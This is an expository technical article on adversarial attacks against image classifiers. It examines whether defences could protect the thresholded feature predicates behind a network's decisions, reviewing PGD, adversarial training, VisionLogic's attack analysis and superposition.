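# Defending classifiers by protecting the predicates behind their decisions

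## What is a predicate, and what would it mean to defend one?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "panda" or "fox". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a long list of internal numbers from the picture and turn them into a score for each class. An adversarial example is an input designed to make the classifier give a wrong answer, often by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The best-known defences either clean the picture before the network processes it or train the network to give the same answer when the picture changes slightly.

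Another option is to defend the reasons behind the classifier's answer. Some methods explain a neural network's decision using predicates, which are true-or-false statements about an input, usually of the form "this internal number is past its threshold". A successful attack switches off predicates that supported the right class, switches on predicates for other classes, or both. A defence might therefore try to keep the right class's predicates on and all the others off.

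### How attacks and defences work

The usual illustration, also used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly. An attacker adds a small, carefully chosen pattern of changes, and the network then names a different animal, although the two pictures look the same to people. The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which also reported that examples made for one network often fool another with different training data or a different number of layers. The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it through 2004 work on spam filters to a 1988 paper.

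To study attacks precisely, researchers must specify what the attacker may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the common definition: an altered input $x'$ is an adversarial example for a natural input $x$ if the network misclassifies $x'$ and the distance between the two is at most a small number $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the attacker cannot change any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. A typical limit for small colour photographs is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness steps out of 256.

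Real attackers don't always face such a limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers will put up with odd cropping or a large border, so the attacker doesn't need to hide the changes. Carlini and colleagues accept that the small-change setting is a poor match for real threats. They defend it by arguing that a network that fails there will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker too.

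The standard attack within a size limit is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss, which gives for each pixel the direction of change that raises the loss. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, each step is

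$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label and $S$ is the set of allowed changes. The attacker moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ then brings the total change back within $S$. The loss eventually stops rising as these steps are repeated. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that gradient-based attacks will not do much better than PGD.

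Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained networks on examples from a quick attack, and Mądry and colleagues wrote the general problem as a contest between a minimum and a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part looks for the most harmful allowed change $\delta$ to each training input. The outer part adjusts the network so that even this change does little damage. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner part, and ordinary training handles the outer part.

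Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and size limit. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested the same defence, adversarial training, at a limit of 0.031 and got 47%. Their ordinary network classified 95% of the unaltered photographs correctly. These early figures hint at a loss of accuracy that persists. NIST still counts adversarial training among the most promising mitigations and still lists lower accuracy as a drawback.

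Robust accuracy also depends on how strong the attack was. Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to assume that the attacker knows the defence completely, and to test it with an adaptive attack, which is one built against that particular defence. Their main worry is gradient masking, in which a defence can make PGD fail by leaving it without a usable gradient. The harmful inputs still exist, and an attacker can find them with a different loss function or enough queries to the network. Athalye and colleagues found this fault in seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference.

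### From features to predicates

The predicates that matter most here sit at the very end of the network. Everything before the last step, the encoder, turns a picture $x$ into $d$ numbers $z_1(x), \dots, z_d(x)$, the features. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 of them, and ViT-B/16, an image network of the transformer type, has 768. The final linear layer holds a weight $W_{kj}$ for every pair of class $k$ and feature $j$ and a bias $b_k$ for every class. It computes the score

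$$F_k(x) = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{d} W_{kj}\, z_j(x),$$

and the network's answer is the class with the highest score, which mathematicians write as $\arg\max_k F_k(x)$. The margin of the correct class $c$ over a rival $k$ is $F_c(x) - F_k(x)$. When it falls below zero, the rival wins.

A made-up network with three features and three classes is enough to explain the rest. For a photograph of a fox, the network's features have the values 4, 3 and 1.

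| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Bias | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value for this image | 4 | 3 | 1 | | |
| Weights for fox | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Weights for wolf | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Weights for church | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

Fox wins by a margin of 0.8 over wolf. Feature 2 supports both foxes and churches. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports such a feature in ResNet-50, which responds to fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular.

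VisionLogic is a method for explaining a finished classifier without retraining it, and it exists in two versions that define predicates differently. In the version of March 2025 each feature $j$ has one threshold, the lowest value it takes on any image where it ranks first among the features:

$$T_j = \min\{\, z_j(x) : \text{feature } j \text{ ranks first on } x \,\}, \qquad p_j(x) = 1 \text{ if } z_j(x) \ge T_j.$$

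Networks that use the activation function GELU, which lets some negative values through, get two predicates per feature, one for each sign. The method then describes each class by conjunctions of predicates, such as "$p_1$ and $p_2$ are both true". To classify a new image from its predicates alone, it computes an average-rank score $S(x,c)$ for each class $c$ from the ranks of the predicates and uses these scores to choose the class.

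For an image that the network assigns to class $c$, the September 2026 version first sorts the features by their contribution $W_{cj} z_j(x)$ to that class's score, from largest to smallest. It starts from the biases alone and adds the features to all the class scores one at a time, in that order, until class $c$ leads. For the fox photograph, the contributions are 4, 3 and 0.5. With feature 1 alone, fox has 4 and wolf has 4.6, so wolf leads. Adding feature 2 brings fox to 7 and wolf to 5.2, so the procedure stops with features 1 and 2 selected.

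The thresholds come from these selections, separately for each class. Let $A_{c,j}$ be the set of correctly classified training images of class $c$ on which the method selected feature $j$ with a value of zero or more. The threshold is the feature's lowest value on those images:

$$T_{c,j} = \min\{\, z_j(x) : x \text{ belongs to } A_{c,j} \,\}.$$

The predicate $p_{c,j}$ is true for an image when feature $j$ is at least $T_{c,j}$ there.

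For negative values, the rule uses a maximum instead of the minimum and "at most" instead of "at least".

The two definitions can disagree about the same image. Suppose the invented network has only three relevant training images for feature 2. The feature ranked first on one fox, with a value of 5.1, and on a church, with 3.6. On another fox it ranked second, with 2.4, and the method still selected it. The March rule gives a single threshold of 3.6, so the predicate is false for the photograph in the table, where feature 2 is 3. The September rule gives thresholds of 2.4 for fox and 3.6 for church, so the fox predicate is true. A defender therefore has to say which definition of the predicate they are protecting. Both rules also take a minimum, so one unusual training image can lower a threshold and make the predicate easier to satisfy.

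In the September version, Geng and colleagues analysed four networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The median image had 7 active predicates and 3 selected features in ViT-B/16, and 2 active predicates and 1 selected feature in ResNet-50. These numbers are encouraging because they suggest that a defence would have few predicates to protect. However, the selection procedure treats every remaining feature as zero, and an attacker has no reason to leave them at zero.

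A predicate can also be active on an image without the method selecting its feature. In one ViT class, a certain predicate was active on 78.1% of the images, but the method selected its feature on only 10.0%. It isn't obvious whether a defence should focus on activity or selection. A single feature can also serve many classes. In ConvNeXt-Base, a recent convolutional network, the method selected one feature in at least 1% of the images in each of 534 classes. Keeping that feature active to protect one class would probably also keep it active for several hundred others.

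The thresholds carry over well to new photographs. When a selected feature on an unseen image had a matching predicate from training, it met the predicate's threshold in 97.4% to 98.9% of cases, depending on the network. The predicate failed in the other 1.1% to 2.6%, even though nobody had attacked the images, so a defence that treats every failed predicate as a sign of attack would raise some false alarms.

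### What the predicates stand for

A threshold on feature 1,878 means little to a person. VisionLogic connects predicates to image content by ablation, which means removing part of the image and checking what happens. The March version overwrites regions with random noise. The September version uses heatmaps to pick the region likely to drive the feature, blurs it, and accepts it if the predicate switches off. In a test on 100 images per network, this succeeded for 274 of 276 predicates in ViT-B/16 and 116 of 129 in ResNet-50.

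The ResNet result is weaker than it first appears. The accepted regions covered a median of 46% of the image, and randomly placed rectangles of about the same area switched off 105 of the 129 predicates. Blurring nearly half a photograph will disturb many features, and Geng and colleagues note that the blur may produce artefacts of its own. The link between a predicate and a nameable thing like "fox ears" is often a reasonable guess, but a defence should not rely on it too heavily.

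*NeuroLogic* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) presents a closely related method that builds predicates at any layer of a network, not only the last. It chooses each threshold $t$ to separate one class from the rest as cleanly as possible. To do this, it maximises purity, which is the share of the class's inputs at or above $t$ plus the share of all other inputs below it. A perfect separator scores 2. The method then joins the predicates into rules of the form "(this and this) or (that and not that)" and shortens the rules with a decision tree.

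Its main test used a six-layer language model that sorts tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness with 80.59% accuracy. Rules from the first layer got 38.92% of the tweets right, rules from the fourth 66.92%, and rules from the sixth 80.58%, almost matching the model. If that pattern holds more widely, predicates near the end of a network describe its decision far better than early ones, which is a good reason to begin a defence there, though an attack may begin elsewhere.

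### Defending the input, the output or the predicates

A defence of the input tries to remove the harmful change or reject the picture. Athalye and colleagues describe a common type in which a preprocessor $g$ cleans the picture $x$ and the classifier $f$ then works on $g(x)$. Since $g$ must leave ordinary pictures nearly unchanged, an attacker can often ignore it when computing gradients and attack almost as before.

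A defence of the output tries to keep the label the same. For an input $x$ of class $i$, its goal is

$$F_i(x') - F_j(x') > 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within } \epsilon \text{ of } x \text{ and every other class } j.$$

Adversarial training makes a network more likely to meet this condition, and formal verification can sometimes prove that the network meets it for a given input. Because the condition concerns only the scores, a network could meet it even if the features behind the winning score change completely.

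A defence of the predicates tries to keep those features on the correct side of their thresholds. In the invented network, an attacker who lowers feature 2 from 3 to 2.3 switches the fox predicate off, but fox still wins by 6.8 to 6.56, so the label stays the same while the reason for it changes. If the attacker instead leaves features 1 and 2 alone and raises feature 3 from 1 to 2, wolf wins by 8.2 to 8, although the fox predicates haven't changed. Keeping the right predicates on is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the correct label, and a defence would have to cover the rival classes' features too. It would also have to work on the feature values themselves, because VisionLogic's predicates only describe the decision, which the network still makes from continuous numbers. Putting hard thresholds into the decision would cause gradient masking, because the attacker's gradient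 would be zero almost everywhere.

Researchers in formal verification reached a similar idea before VisionLogic. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) used a simple predicate, whether a neuron's output is positive. For each class, they collected a neural activation pattern, which specifies a set of neurons that should be on and a set that should be off. A loose pattern for the handwritten digit 0 matched 967 of 980 test images of zeros, but also 20 images of other digits. A stricter pattern matched only one image of another digit but missed almost 200 of the zeros. For some patterns, they could prove that every input matching the pattern gets the right label. These patterns covered up to 84% of the test images, while proofs about the surroundings of training images covered none.

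Such a proof guarantees the label only while the pattern holds, and leaves open whether an attacker can break the pattern. Geng and colleagues also checked only inputs that both lie within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and follow the pattern, which excludes exactly the attacks that work by switching the pattern's neurons. A defender would also have to show that no allowed change to the picture can switch those neurons. This is easier for shorter patterns, so *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the smallest set of neuron states that is still enough for the proof.

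## What happens to the predicates when a classifier is attacked?

VisionLogic's predicates describe a decision, so comparing them before and after an attack gives a rough account of how the attack worked. Geng and colleagues made this comparison in the March 2025 version of the method. They observed that an attack often deactivates the correct class's top-ranked predicates and activates predicates of other classes at the same time. In their classification, an attack has a deactivation cause (Type I) if the lost predicates alone would change the prediction, and a new-activation cause (Type II) if the newly active predicates alone would change it.

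Both can occur in the invented three-feature network. If an attacker lowers feature 2 of the fox photograph from 3 to 1.9, the wolf score exceeds the fox score by 6.48 to 6.4. The fox predicate for feature 2, which has a threshold of 2.4, switches off and no predicate switches on, so this is a pure deactivation. The earlier attack on the same photograph, which raised feature 3 from 1 to 2, is a pure new activation if wolf has a predicate for feature 3 with a threshold of, say, 1.8. That predicate switches on while both fox predicates stay true. A defence that held feature 2 above its threshold would have stopped the attack on feature 2 but not the one on feature 3.

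The March text calls both causes "Type II", which makes it hard to follow. A later version, *From Neuron Activations to Causally Grounded Concept Rules*, calls them Type A and Type B.

### One photograph of a jay

Geng and colleagues illustrate the two causes with a photograph of a jay, on which three predicates were active. One of them, $p_{489}$, often responds to birds' beaks. They changed the photograph with PGD, Gaussian noise (which adds a random amount to every pixel) and pixelation (which replaces small blocks of the picture with flat colour). Each change made the classifier give a wrong answer.

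| Change to the picture | Network's answer | Jay predicates still on | New predicates | Cause assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | jay | 669, 844, 489 | | |
| PGD | tray | 844, 489 | 1220, 537 | New activation |
| Gaussian noise | badger | 669, 844, 489 | 2032, 1074, 2028 and others | New activation |
| Pixelation | black grouse | none | 2028, 376, 1940, 211 and others | Deactivation |

The noise case is clear. All three jay predicates survived, and a crowd of new ones outweighed them.

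The PGD case is less clear, because $p_{669}$ switched off at the same time as two new predicates switched on. Geng and colleagues call it a new activation because $p_{1220}$ greatly increases the score for "tray". They may well be right, but they don't show that the answer would still have been "tray" with $p_{669}$ left on.

Pixelation has a different problem, because the answer "black grouse" can only have come from the new predicates. If the three jay predicates had switched off and nothing had replaced them, no predicate would have been active, and the rule model (the simplified classifier that picks a class from the predicates alone) would have had nothing to score. The case counts as a deactivation only if going from "jay" to no answer counts as a changed prediction.

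The predicate $p_{2028}$ was also active in both of the corrupted pictures, although the network classified one as a badger and the other as a grouse. It may respond to damaged texture in general and have little to do with either animal. One photograph isn't enough to confirm this, but it is a reason not to assume that every newly active predicate is evidence for the class the network predicts.

### The count over 1,000 images

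For the systematic test, Geng and colleagues sampled 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set and applied one successful attack of each kind to each image. They did this for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-Base, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in small windows. Each cell lists the number of deactivation causes, followed by the number of new-activation causes.

| | Gaussian noise | Pixelation | PGD |
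|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79 / 921 | 214 / 786 | 377 / 623 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 116 / 884 | 329 / 671 | 561 / 439 |
| ViT-B/16 | 149 / 851 | 267 / 733 | 653 / 347 |
| Swin-T | 109 / 891 | 298 / 702 | 612 / 388 |

In every network, new activations account for at least 85% of the noise cases and 67% of the pixelation cases. They also account for most of the PGD cases in ResNet-50, but in the other three networks deactivation is the more common cause.

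Geng and colleagues explain the noise and pixelation counts by how each corruption changes the image. Noise disturbs all the active predicates at once and often activates new ones. Pixelation does much the same but also removes the fine detail that existing predicates depend on, so more of them switch off. In their interpretation, PGD adds or deactivates predicates depending on which is quicker, and that depends on how many predicates an explanation contains. In the March version, the average explanation had 9.49 predicates in ResNet-50, 33.75 in ConvNeXt-Base, 42.63 in ViT-B/16 and 53.58 in Swin-T. A new predicate has more influence when there are few others, so PGD would mostly add predicates in ResNet-50 and deactivate them in the transformers.

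The arithmetic behind the rule model supports only half of this. Each class $c$ has a ranking of predicates, with its most characteristic predicate in first place. The score of a class is the average rank of the predicates that are active on the image:

$$S(x,c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in A(x)} R_c(i).$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of active predicates, $m$ is their number and $R_c(i)$ is the rank of predicate $i$ for class $c$. The class with the lowest average rank $S$ wins. Switching on a predicate of rank $r$ changes the average by $(r-S)/(m+1)$, and switching one off changes it by $(S-r)/(m-1)$. A longer list therefore reduces the effect of adding a predicate, as Geng and colleagues suggest, but it reduces the effect of removing one just as much. To explain why PGD shifts to deactivating predicates in the transformers, one also has to assume that it switches off many at once, which a long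 list at least makes possible.

The same formula may bias the counts towards new activations. Suppose the three jay predicates rank 1, 2 and 3 for "jay", an average of 2. Losing the first raises the average to 2.5, while gaining a predicate that ranks 200th for "jay" raises it to 51.5. More generally, when the network confidently recognises a class, losing one of that class's predicates can move the average only a little, but gaining a predicate that ranks low for the class can move it a lot. In the network's own final layer, by contrast, a feature just above its threshold changes each score by its value times a weight, so it may have little effect.

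The pattern across the four networks is also too irregular to fully support the explanation. Swin-T has longer explanations than ViT-B/16 but fewer deactivation causes, though the gap is only 41 images and could be partly chance. The order of the networks also changes under the September 2026 definition of a predicate. ConvNeXt-Base and Swin-T then have medians of 9 and 15 active predicates per image, compared with 7 for ViT-B/16, so the network with the most deactivation causes has the second-shortest list.

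The activation function could also be responsible. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which never outputs a negative number, so each feature has one predicate. The other three networks use GELU and have up to two predicates per feature. Four networks are too few to tell whether the length of the explanations or the activation function is responsible.

### How much weight the counts can bear

The two counts in every cell of the table add up to 1,000, so each case was put in exactly one of two categories. But the definitions allow four outcomes. The lost predicates alone might be enough to change the prediction, the new ones alone might be enough, either might be enough without the other, or both might be needed. The last two matter a great deal to a defender, because blocking only one of the changes achieves nothing if either is enough, but stops the attack if both are needed. Geng and colleagues acknowledge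 that the two changes often occur together, but don't explain how they assigned such cases.

Separating the four outcomes would not be hard. For each attacked image, one could start from the original predicates, switch off only those that the attack switched off, and recompute the rule model's answer. One could then start again from the original predicates and switch on only the newly active ones. This would explain only the rule model's behaviour, which doesn't always match the network's. In the March version, the two agreed on 62.21% to 72.10% of images, depending on the network. The later version reports agreement of 75% to 88%, but only among the 80% to 89% of images that received an explanation. Agreement across all images is therefore still about 63% to 72%.

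So for about three images in ten, or nearly four in ten for the worst network, the rule model fails to reproduce the decision even before an attack. Geng and colleagues don't say whether they excluded such images from the sample, and they give no agreement figure for attacked images, where the match could easily be worse. The noise results are lopsided enough to hold up despite a good deal of mislabelling, but the PGD results are not. Moving 62 of the 1,000 ConvNeXt-Base cases from one category to the other would reverse the majority, and in ResNet-50 it would take 124.

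Two of the three columns also describe corruptions, Gaussian noise and pixelation, rather than attacks, since neither uses knowledge of the network or searches for a harmful change. Noise strong enough to fool a network on every picture in a sample is probably easy to see. A defender learns more from the PGD counts, where neither cause dominates. However, Geng and colleagues state no size limit for the PGD attack. If it could make large changes, the predicates may have moved much further than they would under the limits that robustness tests normally use.

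All four networks had ordinary training, not adversarial training. This is a serious gap, because any protection of predicates would have to beat or build on adversarial training, which could also change which predicates an attacker can move.

The PGD counts may also be out of date. The later version fits its thresholds by training instead of taking a minimum, which should change the state of some predicates, but its counts are identical to those of March 2025. Geng and colleagues probably carried the table over. The main text of the September 2026 version no longer contains the analysis. The counts are still evidence that both causes occur under PGD, but the exact proportions are provisional. Geng and colleagues had left defences to future work.

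### Lowering the right score and raising the wrong one

There is a mathematical reason to expect both. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, which for a picture of class $c$ is

$$L = -F_c(x) + \log \sum_k e^{F_k(x)}.$$

If $q_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, the derivative of this loss with respect to the right class's score is $-(1-q_c)$, and with respect to each rival's score it is $q_k$. The rivals' probabilities add up to $1-q_c$, so at every step the downward push on the right class is exactly as strong as the combined upward push on its rivals. One effect can still be larger than the other, because how far each score moves depends on how easily the pixels can change it.

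Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured the balance between the two. They worked mainly with attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class, the target. They took a finished adversarial picture, divided it into regions of 13 by 13 pixels, and removed the attacker's change from one region at a time. Two numbers describe what each region had contributed: $d_0$, the amount by which the right class's score recovers, and $d_t$, the amount by which the target's score falls. They combined these into

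$$r = \log_2 \frac{d_t}{d_0}.$$

A value below −1 means that the change in that region suppressed the right class more than twice as much as it promoted the target. A value above 1 means the reverse, and Xu and colleagues call values in between balanced. Unlike the VisionLogic table, this scheme includes a category for changes that do both.

All three kinds can occur in one picture. When the attack made the network classify a Japanese spaniel as a "bullfrog", the suppressing changes were on the dog's face, and the promoting ones were in the regions that served as evidence for a bullfrog's face. In a badger misclassified as a "computer", the changes in most regions mainly promoted the target. Choosing a different target also moved the promoting changes. These are individual examples, so they don't give a typical proportion to compare with the VisionLogic counts.

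An experiment by Xu and colleagues bears on whether an attacker needs both routes. They used a class activation map, a heatmap of the places in a picture that support a given class, to find the regions of a flatworm photograph that most supported the label "flatworm". They allowed the attack to change only those regions. The attack still changed the classifier's label to "knot", but the largest local distortion rose from 0.25 to 1.2.

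Part of that increase could be because the attacker had fewer pixels to change. However, when they confined attacks to the regions with the greatest effect on the two scores, the attacks also changed far fewer pixels but needed no extra strength. Location seems to matter, because the attacker loses access to the places where evidence for the target can grow. If this carries over to predicates, a defence that blocked only new activations would make a targeted attack harder but not prevent it. It might not hinder an attacker who would accept any wrong answer.

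### The same movement in named concepts

Changes in scores don't show which features changed, so Xu and colleagues also looked inside a ResNet-152. They used network dissection, which matches a network's internal units to concepts in pictures with labels for every pixel. It marks a unit as active wherever its value is in the top 5% of its values across the dataset. This test is almost a predicate, but it applies to each location in a picture rather than to the whole picture.

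In the last group of layers, an attack that made the network classify a table lamp as a "studio couch" weakened the units for lamps and strengthened those for sofas. An attack that made it classify an airliner as a "seashore" weakened the units for aeroplanes and strengthened those for beaches. The unit for blue stayed active throughout, presumably because sky and sea are both blue. An attacker doesn't need to switch off a feature that the correct class and the target share, so a shared predicate could remain intact while the prediction fails. This fits the jay example, in which the beak predicate was still on when the network classified the image as "tray", though it is hard to see what a tray and a beak have in common.

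Xu and colleagues also compared the units that attacks changed most with random sets of units. The sensitive units matched human concepts significantly better in most comparisons, and the link was stronger in deep layers. They report that masking sensitive units tied to the target class improved robustness but slightly reduced ordinary accuracy. These results are preliminary, and a defender normally doesn't know the target class in advance.

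Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, followed named concepts across whole groups of pictures. They studied a ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into ten classes, and fitted a linear map from its features into the space where the model CLIP places both pictures and captions. Their "strength predicates" compare two concepts. For example, "wheels > ears" is true when the mapped picture lies closer to captions about wheels than to captions about ears. Eighteen concepts give 324 such predicates, 72 of which compare a concept relevant to trucks with an irrelevant one.

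Hu and colleagues measured the share of truck pictures that satisfied each comparison before and after a PGD attack. The attack, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, reduced the network's accuracy from 96.73% to 0%. The share fell by more than 5 percentage points for most of the truck comparisons, including "wheels > tail" and "metallic > long-snout". It changed little for a few others, such as "rectangular > horns" and "long > ears". Pictures of other things that the network misclassified as trucks after the attack came to satisfy most of the truck comparisons.

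This agrees with the promotion and suppression that Xu and colleagues saw, but it can't show which of the two causes an error. Apart from ties, "wheels > tail" is true exactly when "tail > wheels" is false, so whenever one predicate switches off, its reverse switches on. The measurements also depend on a map that Hu and colleagues fitted to normal pictures. The map explained about 79% of the variation on test pictures and may be less accurate for attacked ones.

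They repeated the test with PGD under the $\ell_2$ distance, which limits the combined size of all the pixel changes. Accuracy stayed at 96.3% and the truck comparisons held. Their conclusion that the network is robust to this attack is too generous, because they again used 8/255 as the limit, which allows far smaller changes under $\ell_2$. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour picture by 8/255 gives a combined change 388 times this limit. The test is still a useful check on the method, since it shows that the predicates stay the same when the attack barely changes the picture.

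In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019) describe an attack that caused a red-winged blackbird to be classified as a "red-faced cormorant". The attack lowered the predicted value of "orange wing" and raised that of "red head". They trained a model to predict such attributes from ResNet-152 features and choose the class whose attributes matched most closely. They attacked the ordinary classifier, not the attribute model, on three datasets with 50 animal classes, 230 varied classes and 200 bird species, respectively.

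For most attacked pictures that were misclassified, the predicted attributes were closer to those of the wrong class than to those of the right one. This is partly by design, because the attribute model uses that distance to choose the class. How far the attributes moved is more informative. On the two broader datasets, they moved less than the distance between the right and wrong classes, so an attack could succeed without turning one full description into another. On the birds, they often moved about as far as that distance. Gulshad and colleagues made these comparisons on the 20% of attributes that changed most, which probably exaggerates the movement.

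They then used a separate object detector to look for the predicted attributes in the pictures. It could often locate attributes that the right and wrong classes share, such as a brown wing, but not those that belonged only to the wrong class, which nothing in the picture supported. A defence might use this mismatch between predicted and detected attributes to recognise a false new activation, although their attacks were not designed to fool the detector as well.

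Gulshad and colleagues also tested adversarially trained networks, which are missing from the VisionLogic counts. On the 50 animal classes, adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked pictures from about 5% to about 83% at the largest size limit, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures from about 93% to about 89%. The 83% is surprisingly high compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, so the attack may have been weak. When the trained network classified an attacked picture correctly, its attributes resembled those of a clean picture. When it failed, the attributes moved towards the wrong class, as they had in the ordinary network. Adversarial training seems to have made that movement less common without changing its direction.

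## Are the predicates the cause of the error, or only the place where it shows?

An attacker changes pixels, and the encoder turns the altered picture into altered features. Some of those features cross their thresholds, which switches their predicates and changes the sum in the final layer. So a switched predicate may be only a symptom of an encoder that turns an invisible change to the picture into a large change in the features. If so, guarding a few thresholds would leave the encoder's fault in place, and the attacker could reach the wrong label through other features.

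### Encoder errors and head errors

Hu and colleagues tried to locate the fault using the same ResNet-18 and the same map into CLIP's space as in their study of truck concepts. For each picture the network misclassified, CLIP predicted the class twice, once from the picture itself and once from the network's mapped features. If the predictions differ, the features no longer describe the picture properly, and Hu and colleagues blame the encoder. If they agree, the features still indicate the right class, and the fault lies in the head, the final linear layer.

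The network misclassified 163 ordinary test pictures. The method only works on pictures that CLIP classifies correctly, which left 145 errors. Of these, 61 were encoder errors and 84 were head errors. After a PGD attack, 93.27% of the errors were encoder errors.

To check the method, Hu and colleagues randomised the weights of a few neurons. When they damaged neurons throughout the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. But when they damaged only one block of layers inside the encoder, it attributed 1,183 errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the head, so it can mistake an encoder fault for a head fault. It can also miss a head fault, because it counts a picture with both faults as an encoder error. The 93% is a rough figure because it comes from one network and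 one dataset.

It also weakens the case for defending predicates less than it seems to. An attack on the picture doesn't change the head's weights, so the encoder's output must have changed in every case. The result adds that the features usually changed so much that CLIP also recognised a different class in them, so retraining the head alone would probably not have corrected those errors. But the predicates describe the encoder's output, so "the encoder failed" and "the predicates changed" can be two descriptions of the same event.

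### Fragile patterns that predict the class

The encoder may not even be malfunctioning. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that pictures contain patterns which people can't see but which really do help to predict the class. Their definition of a feature covers any number $f(x)$ computed from a picture, including those that a network passes to its final layer. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

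$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label, but an adversarial perturbation can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a network learns non-robust features along with robust ones.

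To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target class, and added a small adversarial change that made an ordinary network assign the picture to that class. They then relabelled the picture to match, so one that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on only these pictures and tested them on normal ones. If adversarial changes were meaningless noise, the new networks should have done no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

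| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, with a random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, with a fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The bottom row is the most convincing. In the random version, a little visible evidence for the target class may have leaked into the pictures and helped the network. In the fixed version, the visible evidence consistently pointed to the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would have failed on normal pictures.

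A newly active predicate may therefore be working correctly. If a wolf predicate becomes active on a fox photograph because the attacker added a faint pattern that normally goes with wolves, the predicate has detected a pattern that is in the image. A defender who suppresses it would remove evidence that helps with real wolves, which could be one reason robust networks are less accurate on clean pictures.

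The account doesn't cover all adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues themselves note that Preetum Nakkiran built some that don't use such patterns, and a new network trained on his examples learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful at all. Ilyas and colleagues extracted these features from networks trained with labels, so they may be useful mainly to networks trained the same way.

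### How superposition could switch on an unrelated predicate

Another explanation involves superposition. A layer with $n$ numbers can store $n$ properties without overlap if each has its own direction, at right angles to the rest. In superposition, the layer stores more than $n$ properties by letting their directions overlap. This works because most properties are absent from most pictures, so they seldom interfere with each other. Researchers in this area call the stored properties "features", though a feature in this sense can be spread across many of the layer's numbers.

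Suppose that property $i$ has the direction $v_i$, of length 1, and is present in the amount $a_i$. The layer's output $h$ is the sum of all the $a_i v_i$. Reading off property $j$ gives

$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other properties. If 100 of them each overlap with "church" by 0.1, raising one by 0.05 adds 0.005 to the reading for "church", which is negligible against any sensible threshold. Raising all 100 by the same amount adds 0.5. Ordinary pictures almost never produce such a coordinated shift, but an attacker can search for one.

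An attacker can manipulate a single feature in the final layer in the same way, because its value also includes contributions from every property whose direction partly aligns with it. A church predicate could then switch on even though the attacker added nothing that resembles a church to either a person or a machine. Interference differs in this respect from the fragile patterns of Ilyas and colleagues.

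### Do attacks use the overlap?

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first showed the connection in very small networks, which became more vulnerable to attack as they stored more properties per dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more than threefold increase in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The original paper leaves open how far this explains attacks on real networks.

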